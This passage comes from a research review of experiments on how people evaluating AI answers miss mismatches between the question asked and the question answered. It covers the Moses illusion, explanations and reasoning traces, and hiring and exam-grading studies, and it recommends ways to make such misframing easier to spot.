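The best-known remedy is to present the question in a hard-to-read font. Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, gave 32 students the Moses question in either plain black type or a grey script. In plain type 88% answered "two", and in the script 53% did. Allen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, repeated the experiment online with 52 people and found a smaller drop, from 92% to 69%.

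There are good reasons not to print AI answers in grey script. In the original experiment, correct answers to a sound question about Switzerland also fell from 88% to 53%, so the font made people doubt good answers as well as bad ones. Repeat experiments have not supported the broader idea that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled an earlier experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. FORRT's replication database entry *Overcoming intuition* records that a large 2018 project found no benefit for logic problems either.

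People who miss the error may still sense that something is wrong. In three experiments reported in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) had participants answer first under time pressure while doing a second task, and then again at leisure. Some participants avoided the illusion even without time to deliberate. Those who fell for it were less confident than usual in their answers, even in the rushed stage. An evaluator's mild unease about an answer that seems fine may therefore be worth recording, for instance by asking for a confidence rating along with the verdict.

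### From debates to AI answers

Someone checking an AI's answer has several advantages over Rogers and Norton's listeners. The question is usually on the screen, the evaluator can reread the question and the answer, and the evaluator's task is to judge the answer. There is also no speaker to like or dislike, though a chatbot's pleasant manner may have a similar effect. When Rogers and Norton gave the health care answer in writing to 48 people, 94% matched it to the right question, so the comparison was easy for readers who were asked to make it.

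But the instruction that raised recall to 69% told people to notice whether the speaker answered the question. An evaluator told to judge whether an answer is correct could reasonably spend the whole time checking the calculation. It would be better to make "Does this answer the question asked?" a separate item that the evaluator has to fill in. Given what happened in the Moses experiments, anyone who tries this should also count how many sound answers evaluators start rejecting.

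The Moses illusion also makes it doubtful that a visible question is enough. Participants missed the wrong word even though it was in front of them, often with a warning. An evaluator's task ought to be easier, because they can compare two texts, while those participants had to compare the question with their own knowledge. But misframed AI answers can be much closer to the intended problem than health care is to drugs. The clinic's 20% figure uses the right clinic, rule and months, and differs only in which patients it counts. Asking the manager beforehand how patients who go home are different might work better than a general warning, much as the question about Moses's sea did.

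Showing the evaluator the question doesn't help if its wording fits both the intended problem and the one answered, as it did when Aletheia misread "convolution". The evaluator then also needs to see the unstated conditions on the screen, and someone has to write them down first.

Neither line of research tested reasoning traces, since the debate answers contained no step-by-step working and the Moses questions called for a word or two. Both concern how people miss a mismatch, while the experiments on AI explanations measure how a justification affects acceptance. Still, Rogers and Norton's results suggest that restating the problem in a trace could mislead evaluators rather than help them. Their speaker's answer led many listeners to misremember the question he had been asked. If a trace opens by confidently restating the wrong problem, and the evaluator reads several screens of working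 before reaching the answer, the evaluator may remember the restatement instead of the original problem. Repeating the user's original prompt next to the final answer would be a simple precaution.

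## Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong AI advice

Chatbots usually answer a factual question and then add a paragraph of supporting detail. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that this paragraph made people more willing to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Sixteen people using ChatGPT

Kim and colleagues began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT, in its June 2024 version, to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. One question was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo. ChatGPT's first response was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in nine. (In the remaining case it gave no answer.)

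Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They kept their earlier answer in 44 of 47 cases. Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants corrected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. Contradictions also made people suspicious, as when ChatGPT said both that Paris had hosted more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted twice.

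One case closely resembles a misframed answer. A puzzle asked how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if each square gets twice as many as the one before. The familiar version uses a chessboard. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and the participant accepted its answer until the sources revealed the mistake. If ChatGPT calculated correctly for that size, checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the error.

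### The controlled experiment

The first study had so few participants that it could only suggest what to test. Kim and colleagues then ran a preregistered online experiment with 308 participants, who each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious AI model called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta gave the wrong one half the time. Its responses came with or without an explanation and with or without links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources once. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly.

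GPT-4o wrote the explanations after being told which answer was supposedly correct and asked why, so they were post-hoc explanations, not reasoning traces. This method also produced explanations in much the same style for right and wrong answers.

The table shows how often participants' final answers matched Theta's. The values of d′ and c are calculated from those averages.

| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
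|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 5, and Kim and colleagues report no significant difference between the two increases. The explanation's clearest effect was on c, the general tendency to accept. The d′ values are negative because the study used questions that people tend to get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones.

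Sources had a more useful effect, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The people who clicked may also have been more careful in general. These sources were real and mostly accurate, unlike some links that chatbots supply.

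Whether to add an explanation to the sources depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and participants did slightly better with sources alone (52.6% correct) than with both (51.5%). If the same acceptance rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, participants would get 74% correct with both and 69% with sources alone. Explanations therefore seem worth adding for a strong model, even though they make its remaining errors harder to catch.

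Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, adding an explanation raised the average from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for wrong ones, so readers found explanations equally convincing whether the answer was right or wrong. It also cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. That could matter for misframed answers, because asking a follow-up such as "Is that for all patients?" is one of the easiest ways to discover that the response answered the wrong question.

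Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

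Even so, an acceptance rate of about 70% is high for answers that their own explanations contradicted. A misframed answer like the clinic's 20% can be consistent with its explanation, so evaluators may not have even that clue.

### Earlier experiments

Several earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people. Anything that made people defer to the AI would have improved their decisions, and using the AI alone would have produced even better results.

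Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of people working alone. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and others also saw an explanation. On the beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw its answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of that answer were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks.

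That average combined two opposite effects. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. One of the researchers wrote the explanations for the logic questions, condensing those for correct answers from a preparation book and composing equally concise arguments for the incorrect options. For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on those reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

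Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before accepting AI advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to commit to their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. These three designs did not differ significantly, so the results don't show that committing first works better than waiting.

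When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient to replace 8% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 27% of the time if the design slowed them down. People without AI got the same questions right 49% of the time, so slowing participants down recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, slowing them down made almost no difference to accuracy (57% correct against 56%), and participants found the slower designs more complex.

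The AI's mistakes in this experiment were unusually close to misframing. It overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then suggested sensible replacements for the one with the second most. This is strictly a factual error about the photograph, but someone who checked only the flavour and carbohydrate figures would find nothing wrong, and would have to look at the plate again to catch the mistake. About half the people without AI found the right ingredient, compared with almost nobody among those shown the advice immediately. The experiment had no group that received advice without an explanation, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the explanation.

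In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. One group had no help, and the rest saw Wikipedia passages, text from GPT-3.5, or both.

| Help given | Correct when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
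| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People spent about one minute on each claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was nearly the same (74% and 73%). But when the explanation was wrong, they did worse than with no help. Each group had only 16 people, so the smaller differences mean little.

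When participants rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of cases). One explanation said that a claim about a man's death in Massachusetts and burial in New York was false, then gave details that confirmed it. This agrees with what Kim and colleagues found later, and it suggests that evaluators will have trouble catching misframed answers.

Showing arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but people then did worse when the original explanation was right. This approach also may not expose an answer to the wrong problem. A model that has misread the clinic manager's question could generate arguments for and against a 20% improvement without separating the patients who went home from those the clinic admitted.

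### Two accounts of overreliance

Buçinca and colleagues think that people rarely work through each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, which the mere presence of an explanation improves. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that readers who lack time or knowledge fall back on surface features such as fluency. Several of the results fit the idea that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. Participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers equally convincing, and participants in the study by Si and colleagues spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. In Kim's experiment, 28 people wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation.

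*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. An explanation should then reduce overreliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. To check the answer, participants only had to follow the path and look for a wall.

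The highlighted path reduced overreliance only in large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, and not in small or medium ones. Writing the path out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each maze they got right earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

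On this view, many earlier explanations failed because they saved people too little work. Reading highlighted words in a beer review is not much easier than reading the review, and following an argument about a logic question may be as hard as answering the question.

The competence-cue account doesn't easily explain the result for written directions. If any explanation makes an AI seem competent, the directions should have increased overreliance, and they did not. But a list of turns may not signal expertise as a fluent paragraph does, and the researchers had deliberately removed features of the task that encourage trust. The account based on the effort of checking explains why a hard-to-check explanation would fail to reduce overreliance, but not why people would accept more wrong answers with it than without it, as they did in the experiments by Bansal and Kim. Both mechanisms could be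 at work, with the competence cue mattering most when readers can't easily check what they are told.

### Which answers an explanation can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. A highlighted path through a large maze does this, because finding a path is slow but checking one is quick. A list of the factors that most influenced an AI's prediction doesn't let people verify the prediction, because the AI can weigh plausible factors and still be wrong.

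Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies and ask whether the person and AI together did better than either alone. The combination did better in all five cases where the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

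Fok and Weld also describe a maze puzzle that comes very close to misframing. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. The AI names an exit and draws a valid path to it. The path shows that the exit is reachable, but not whether another is closer. They conjecture that this explanation would not help people, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would. They did not test either prediction.

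The clinic's calculation has the same weakness. It could instead show the change for admitted patients, for patients sent home and for everyone, which would be the equivalent of drawing all three paths. The manager would then see a five-minute rise in the row that mattered, without first having to suspect a mistake.

To verify an answer, people also need to know what would count as a solution. This is obvious in a maze, but it was not for Erdős-75, because the published statement was missing a condition.

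Fok and Weld also object to treating every accepted wrong answer as a failure of judgement. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, the person is sensible to accept its answers, even though one will occasionally be wrong. They would rather ask whether the person had good reason to expect the AI to do better. For misframed answers, this suggests deciding separately whether to trust the AI's calculation and whether to trust its reading of the question. The manager may have good reason to trust the AI's arithmetic over their own, but knows better than the AI which patients the question was about.

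### What the accounts imply for misframed answers

None of these experiments was designed to test answers to the wrong problem, and most of their explanations were much shorter than the raw reasoning traces that other researchers have studied, so what follows is inference.

If the effort of checking is what matters, a trace should help with some errors much more than others. For the clinic's 20%, it makes the steps easy to check, but it may not help the manager check whether the model answered the right question unless it also shows clearly which patients were counted. The manager would then accept fewer answers with slips but just as many misframed answers, or even more if checking the sums left the manager satisfied.

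Effort may not be the main obstacle to checking the question. The manager only has to reread one sentence, but has to think of doing so. This may be why payment reduced overreliance in the maze study but had little effect in Speckmann and Unkelbach's Moses experiments. People in the maze study knew what a mistake would look like and needed a reason to look for it, whereas people answering a question about Moses mostly didn't know which word to doubt.

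If a trace works as a competence cue, it should raise acceptance of both answers with slips and misframed answers. In the clinic example, the cue would be partly accurate, because the model did calculate the average competently. An experiment that included both kinds of error could help distinguish the two explanations. Acceptance of slips should fall if the trace works by making checking easier and rise if it works as a competence cue.

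Both accounts suggest putting the information needed for the question check where the evaluator will see it. Under the clinic's answer, a single line could read "This figure covers all 100 patients, including the 60 admitted." A similar line for Aletheia could have said which kind of convolution the proof used. A model could supply such a line even after misreading the question, since the line only has to describe the problem it solved. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it allows verification. Here verification depends on faithfulness, because the line is useful only if it accurately describes the problem the model solved.

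## Hiring decisions where the AI lacks a fact the person has

The manager might read a note under the clinic's 20% that the figure covers all 100 patients and still accept the answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) told 752 people exactly which fact an AI adviser lacked and gave them that fact to use. Participants still agreed with the AI more often when they could see its reasoning.

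### Two factors out of three

Participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that weighted education by 1, experience by 1.2 and fit by 1.5 determined whether hiring was the correct decision, so fit mattered most. The AI didn't have the fit rating, so it solved a two-factor problem instead of the intended three-factor one.

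One candidate had 1 for education (a bachelor's degree from a less prestigious college) and 3 for experience (two to five years). The AI recommended against hiring, partly because the company had turned down someone with the same experience and more education. On all three factors, this candidate's score is:

1 × 1 + 1.2 × 3 + 1.5 × fit = 4.6 + 1.5 × fit

The formula is logistic, which means that it converts a score into a probability:

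chance that hiring is correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − cut-off))

With an invented cut-off of 11.1, which is what a candidate with 3 for everything would score, the chances are as follows.

| Personality fit | Score | Chance that hiring is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 1% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 3% |
| 3 | 9.1 | 12% |
| 4 | 10.6 | 38% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 73% |

If the five fit ratings are equally common, the average chance is 25%, so an AI that knows only education and experience is right to recommend against hiring. A manager who knows that the candidate has a 5 for fit should hire, and would find nothing wrong with the AI's reasoning about the other two factors.

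The AI didn't misread its prompt, which told it to decide on experience and education, so its answer isn't quite misframed in the way Aletheia's was. Its verdict is also often correct for the three-factor problem, as it is here for every fit rating below 5, so agreeing with it is not always a mistake.

The ten past decisions the AI worked from contained a hint that something was missing. Two candidates had identical ratings (3 for education, 2 for experience), but only one got the job. That could have been chance, or a third factor could have mattered. The reasoning that participants saw for the sample candidate doesn't mention the pair.

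### What participants saw

For the first 20 candidates, participants knew only what the AI knew. For the next 20, they also saw a personality fit rating, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it. Participants made their own decision on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation, then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision and never learned which ones were correct. Chen and colleagues chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people who lacked the fit rating and less accurate than people who had it.

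A third of the participants saw a spinner with the words "AI is thinking" and then the recommendation. The others saw either brief or extensive reasoning before the recommendation. For the sample candidate, the brief version is about 60 words long and the extensive one about 180. The brief version is the first paragraph of the extensive one, followed by the verdict.

The researchers had a model rewrite the reasoning for both versions because the original, produced by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, was too long for the experiment. For the extensive version, they prompted the model to give three reasons that supported the decision, told as if the writer were "figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they told it not to use conclusions such as "difficult to decide".

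Chen and colleagues point out that a model's reasoning naturally includes self-checks and signs of uncertainty, which might help people judge when to trust it. Their prompts probably removed much of that, so participants read something closer to a one-sided summary of the reasoning. The results are therefore a better guide to summaries than to the full traces that DeepSeek shows.

### A few points more agreement

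Agreement is the share of final decisions that matched the AI's recommendation, including those where the participant had already reached the same decision alone. The last column shows how much more accurate participants' final decisions were in the second phase than in the first.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement without the fit rating | Agreement with the fit rating | Accuracy gained in the second phase |
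|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Once participants had the third fact, seeing the reasoning raised agreement by 4.0 to 4.4 percentage points. The fit rating improved accuracy by at least 15 points in every group, and seeing the reasoning reduced that improvement by at most about three points. The increases in agreement and the differences in accuracy improvement were statistically significant.

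Based on research on persuasion, Chen and colleagues expected longer arguments to be more convincing, but agreement was almost the same for both lengths. One possible reason is that the text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read. Participants could keep reading after it had finished, but some may have looked only at the opening and the verdict, which were the same in both versions. The extra paragraphs in the sample also mostly repeat the same point about low education and middling experience. We can't learn much about traces that run to several screens from a comparison of 60 words with 180.

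### Worse decisions or a better starting point

Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning "crowds out" what people know. But the accuracy gain is the difference in accuracy between two phases, so it would also shrink if the reasoning had made participants more accurate in the first phase. They do report "modest accuracy gains" from showing reasoning in that phase, when the AI was the better judge.

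The better starting point probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Each decision had only two options, so the reasoning could change the accuracy of final decisions only by changing how often they matched the AI's. In the first phase, agreement was 1.3 points higher with brief reasoning and 2.0 points higher with extensive reasoning, so accuracy could have risen by at most those amounts, and only if the AI was right in every extra case. The gains fell short by 2.0 and 3.2 points, so at least 0.7 and 1.2 points must come from worse decisions in the second phase.

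This calculation assumes that the reasoning did not make people less likely to follow either right or wrong recommendations. If it helped them reject wrong recommendations in the first phase as well as accept right ones, their accuracy could have risen more than their agreement did.

On the same assumption, final accuracy in the second phase was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower with brief reasoning than with none, and 1.2 to 3.2 points lower with extensive reasoning. The significance tests were on the gains, so the evidence that final accuracy fell is weaker, particularly for brief reasoning.

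Agreement rose by about four points while accuracy fell by one to three, so roughly 60% to 85% of the extra agreements must have been with wrong recommendations, and the rest with right ones. That looks more like a general shift towards acceptance than a special weakness for bad advice, much as Kim and colleagues found with explanations. Chen and colleagues do not report acceptance of right and wrong recommendations separately, so d′ can't be calculated.

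The order of the phases may have contributed too. Participants got the third fact only after 20 rounds with an AI that was better at the task than they were, and those who had been reading its reasoning may have become used to following it.

### Knowing about the gap and acting on it

The researchers told participants that the AI's problem lacked a factor, which in effect did the question check for them. The experiment therefore measures how people act on a mismatch they know about. The clinic manager has to notice the mismatch first, and reasoning might help with that. The text about the sample candidate repeatedly mentions education and experience but never personality, so a reader who hadn't been told about the gap might have spotted it. Repeating the experiment without telling participants about the gap would show whether people notice it.

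People may defer to an adviser even when they know it is missing the most important fact. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2025) suggests that people average their own estimate with the algorithm's, and give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something important that it doesn't. For the candidate with a 5 for fit, a manager who works out a 73% chance and averages it with the AI's 25% gets 49%, and narrowly turns the candidate down. The average counts the poor education and experience ratings twice and the excellent fit rating only once.

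Their participants predicted demand for 20 products, and this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Telling people which information the algorithm had used reduced errors by 25%. A further intervention, which encouraged people to use their private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction, reduced them by 34%. Chen's participants already knew which information the AI had used, but the reasoning still made them more likely to agree with it. The reasoning may have increased the weight they gave the AI, though the experiment didn't measure that.

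Reminders about the missing information don't always help either. In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) had 664 people predict house prices with help from a model that lacked data on some features of each house. Prompts about those features made people more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but did not make their predictions more accurate. Raising awareness of the gap during training reduced accuracy among people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, though reminding them of the missing features at each house offset that harm.

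### Whether experts would do better

About 60% of Chen's participants said they had some hiring experience, but the made-up formula gave them little chance to use it. Chen and colleagues think experts might be harder to sway, because they have more confidence in their own knowledge, or easier, because the jargon of their field might persuade them. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment, with experts or anyone else.

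The nearest evidence from experts looks more favourable to showing the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw its standard output, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

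Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to catch the model's errors, but their figures give little support for that. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with the step-by-step explanation. With the standard output, they did so 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the accompanying text was correct. The clearer difference was in right diagnoses, which they followed more often with the step-by-step explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when asked to explain step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The advantage of the step-by-step format remained after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's higher accuracy, but it was not significant among the cases where the model's output was equally good or bad in every format. The model also wasn't missing any fact that the radiologists had, so the study doesn't test whether experts would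 keep relying on a fact the model lacks.

Expertise does offer some protection against bad advice in general. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In hiring, Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters who worked with a low-quality AI learned to use it better and improved their performance, and that these gains came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. Chen's participants got no feedback, so they had less chance to learn where their AI fell short.

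A field experiment on screening proposals for social innovations is closer to Chen's. It involved 72 experts and 156 community screeners (Lane and Boussioux, 2025, *The Narrative AI Advantage*). A later paper on it, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reports that screeners followed the AI's recommendations more often when it explained them in a written narrative, but did not choose better proposals than those who saw only the recommendations. There were also signs that the narratives led screeners to reject more of the promising but unconventional proposals, where a person's own judgement might have helped most.

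## Exam problems judged with and without the reasoning trace

Palod and colleagues showed people the full text that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote while working on hard exam questions, whereas the hiring experiment used reasoning that a second model had shortened and tidied up. They conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. But their figures look more favourable to traces, since people who saw one accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones.

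### Eight answers each

The questions came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges and covered mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight of R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct verdict.

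The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the question and the answer, and another also saw R1's trace. A third saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace, which was under 250 words. The last two groups saw post-hoc explanations by a different model, DeepSeek V3, which had received the question and the answer but not the trace. One explanation argued that the answer was correct, and the other gave reasons why it might or might not be.

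The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. Those rates are used to calculate d′, which measures how well people told the two apart, and c, which measures their general lean (negative means towards acceptance).

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ (rough 95% range) | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 (−0.20 to 0.52) | −0.18 |
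| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 (0.03 to 0.74) | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 (0.08 to 0.80) | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 (0.18 to 0.90) | −0.19 |

### The abstract and the results

Showing the reasoning trace raised acceptance overall, from 57.3% of answers to 64.5%, but the whole increase was in correct answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was 54.2% without the trace and 54.0% with it. Only the one-sided explanation raised acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. In their abstract, however, Palod and colleagues call both traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", and say they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct.

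The researchers also say that two-sided explanations were the only format that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Yet people who saw the trace judged answers correctly as often as those who saw two-sided explanations (about 60% of the time in both groups, against 53% with the answer alone), and their d′ was slightly higher. In the introduction, the researchers say that traces significantly increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their results, false trust was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, and they acknowledge in a footnote that the answer-only group had the highest rate.

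These results don't support a confident conclusion either way. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements (two of the groups seem to have 96, possibly because one person's answers are missing). The difference in d′ between the trace and the answer alone is 0.41, with a 95% range from about −0.10 to 0.92, so the difference could be due to chance. For wrong answers, the range for the difference in acceptance rate runs from 14 percentage points lower with the trace to 14 points higher. These ranges are calculated as if every judgement were independent, but each person made eight and everyone judged four of the same problems, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

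Palod and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems, but they used it only to compare each group with the one that saw the two-sided explanation. In that model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.40 times as high with the trace as with the two-sided explanation, and 1.39 times as high with the answer alone. Neither difference was significant, and the two ratios are almost identical, so again there is no sign that the trace made people more likely to accept wrong answers. An experiment would need about 75 to 80 people per group to reliably detect a difference in d′ of 0.41.

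So the study gives weak evidence that a full trace helps people judge answers they can't check for themselves, and no good evidence that it harms them. In Kim's experiment with factual questions, by contrast, explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The one-sided explanations in this study, the closest match to Kim's, produced much the same pattern.

The difference may arise because a trace can show the model struggling. A model asked to defend an answer will write a fluent defence whether the answer is right or wrong, whereas a trace may wander or contradict itself when the problem is too hard for the model. If those signs of struggle are what helped people, they would be less useful for spotting answers to the wrong problem. When Aletheia misread a problem, the version it solved was often much easier than the intended one, and a model is unlikely to struggle with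 an easy problem.

### Who the trace helped

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The trace seems to have helped those who didn't. People who said they could not solve the problem gave correct verdicts 58.9% of the time with the trace and 46.7% without it. For those who thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 61.7% and 47.4%.

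People who said they knew the answer immediately did worse with the trace (63.6%) than without it (80.0%). There can't have been many of them, given how the researchers chose the participants, so this may be noise. Unlike the others, they also had to give their own answer before seeing R1's. Still, reading a long trace could plausibly lead someone to drop a correct objection. For misframed answers, that matters most for people like the clinic manager, who knows the question well and has less to gain from seeing the working.

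After giving a verdict, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said it had for 56.5% of the traces. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 55.8% of their verdicts were correct.

| Participant's view of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 55.8% |
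| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 66.7% |

When people found the trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, and their d′ was about 0.2, compared with about 0.8 when they did not find it helpful. This fits Palod and colleagues' suggestion that plausible reasoning persuades people to trust the answer.

Participants rated the trace after deciding on the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Their own ratings also determined which of the two rows they fell into, and they may have found traces easier to follow on some problems than on others. The 84% is therefore not an estimate of how a clear trace affects a reader.

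This is still worrying because the trace behind a misframed answer can be clear and correct throughout, and readers would probably find it helpful. If clarity does lead people to accept answers, the average result for traces would understate the risk for misframed answers.

### Arguments for and against

Evaluators accepted wrong answers least often (46.9%) when they saw two-sided explanations, and they still accepted right answers more often than when they saw the answer alone. The clearest statistical result is that one-sided explanations raised the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of 1.73 compared with two-sided ones. If a product shows a justification written after the answer, it seems better to include the case against the answer too.

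The comparison with traces is much closer. People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers about seven percentage points less often than people who saw the trace, and right answers about seven points less often. Those differences cancel out when half the answers are wrong, as they were here. If 90% of the answers were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, people would judge correctly 72% of the time with the trace and 66% with both sides. Two-sided explanations would then be preferable only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about nine times as bad as rejecting a right one. Si's experiment with factual claims showed a similar trade-off.

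Palod and colleagues print one two-sided explanation in full, for a calculus question that R1 got right. The case against the answer is that the model might have misapplied a symmetry rule, made a sign error or forgotten to halve a result. These objections all concern the steps, and none is that R1 might have worked on a different integral from the one in the question. This is hardly surprising, because the prompt asked only for reasons why the answer might be incorrect.

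The method could still help with misframing, because V3 read the question without R1's trace, which could have misled it. A second model given the clinic manager's question and only the claim that waits fell by 20% might well object that the figure could include admitted patients. An evaluator could prompt for such objections directly, for instance by asking the model to list other questions to which the answer would be correct. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would not help in a case like Erdős-75, where the second model would read the same faulty statement as the first.

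### Solving logic problems with a chatbot

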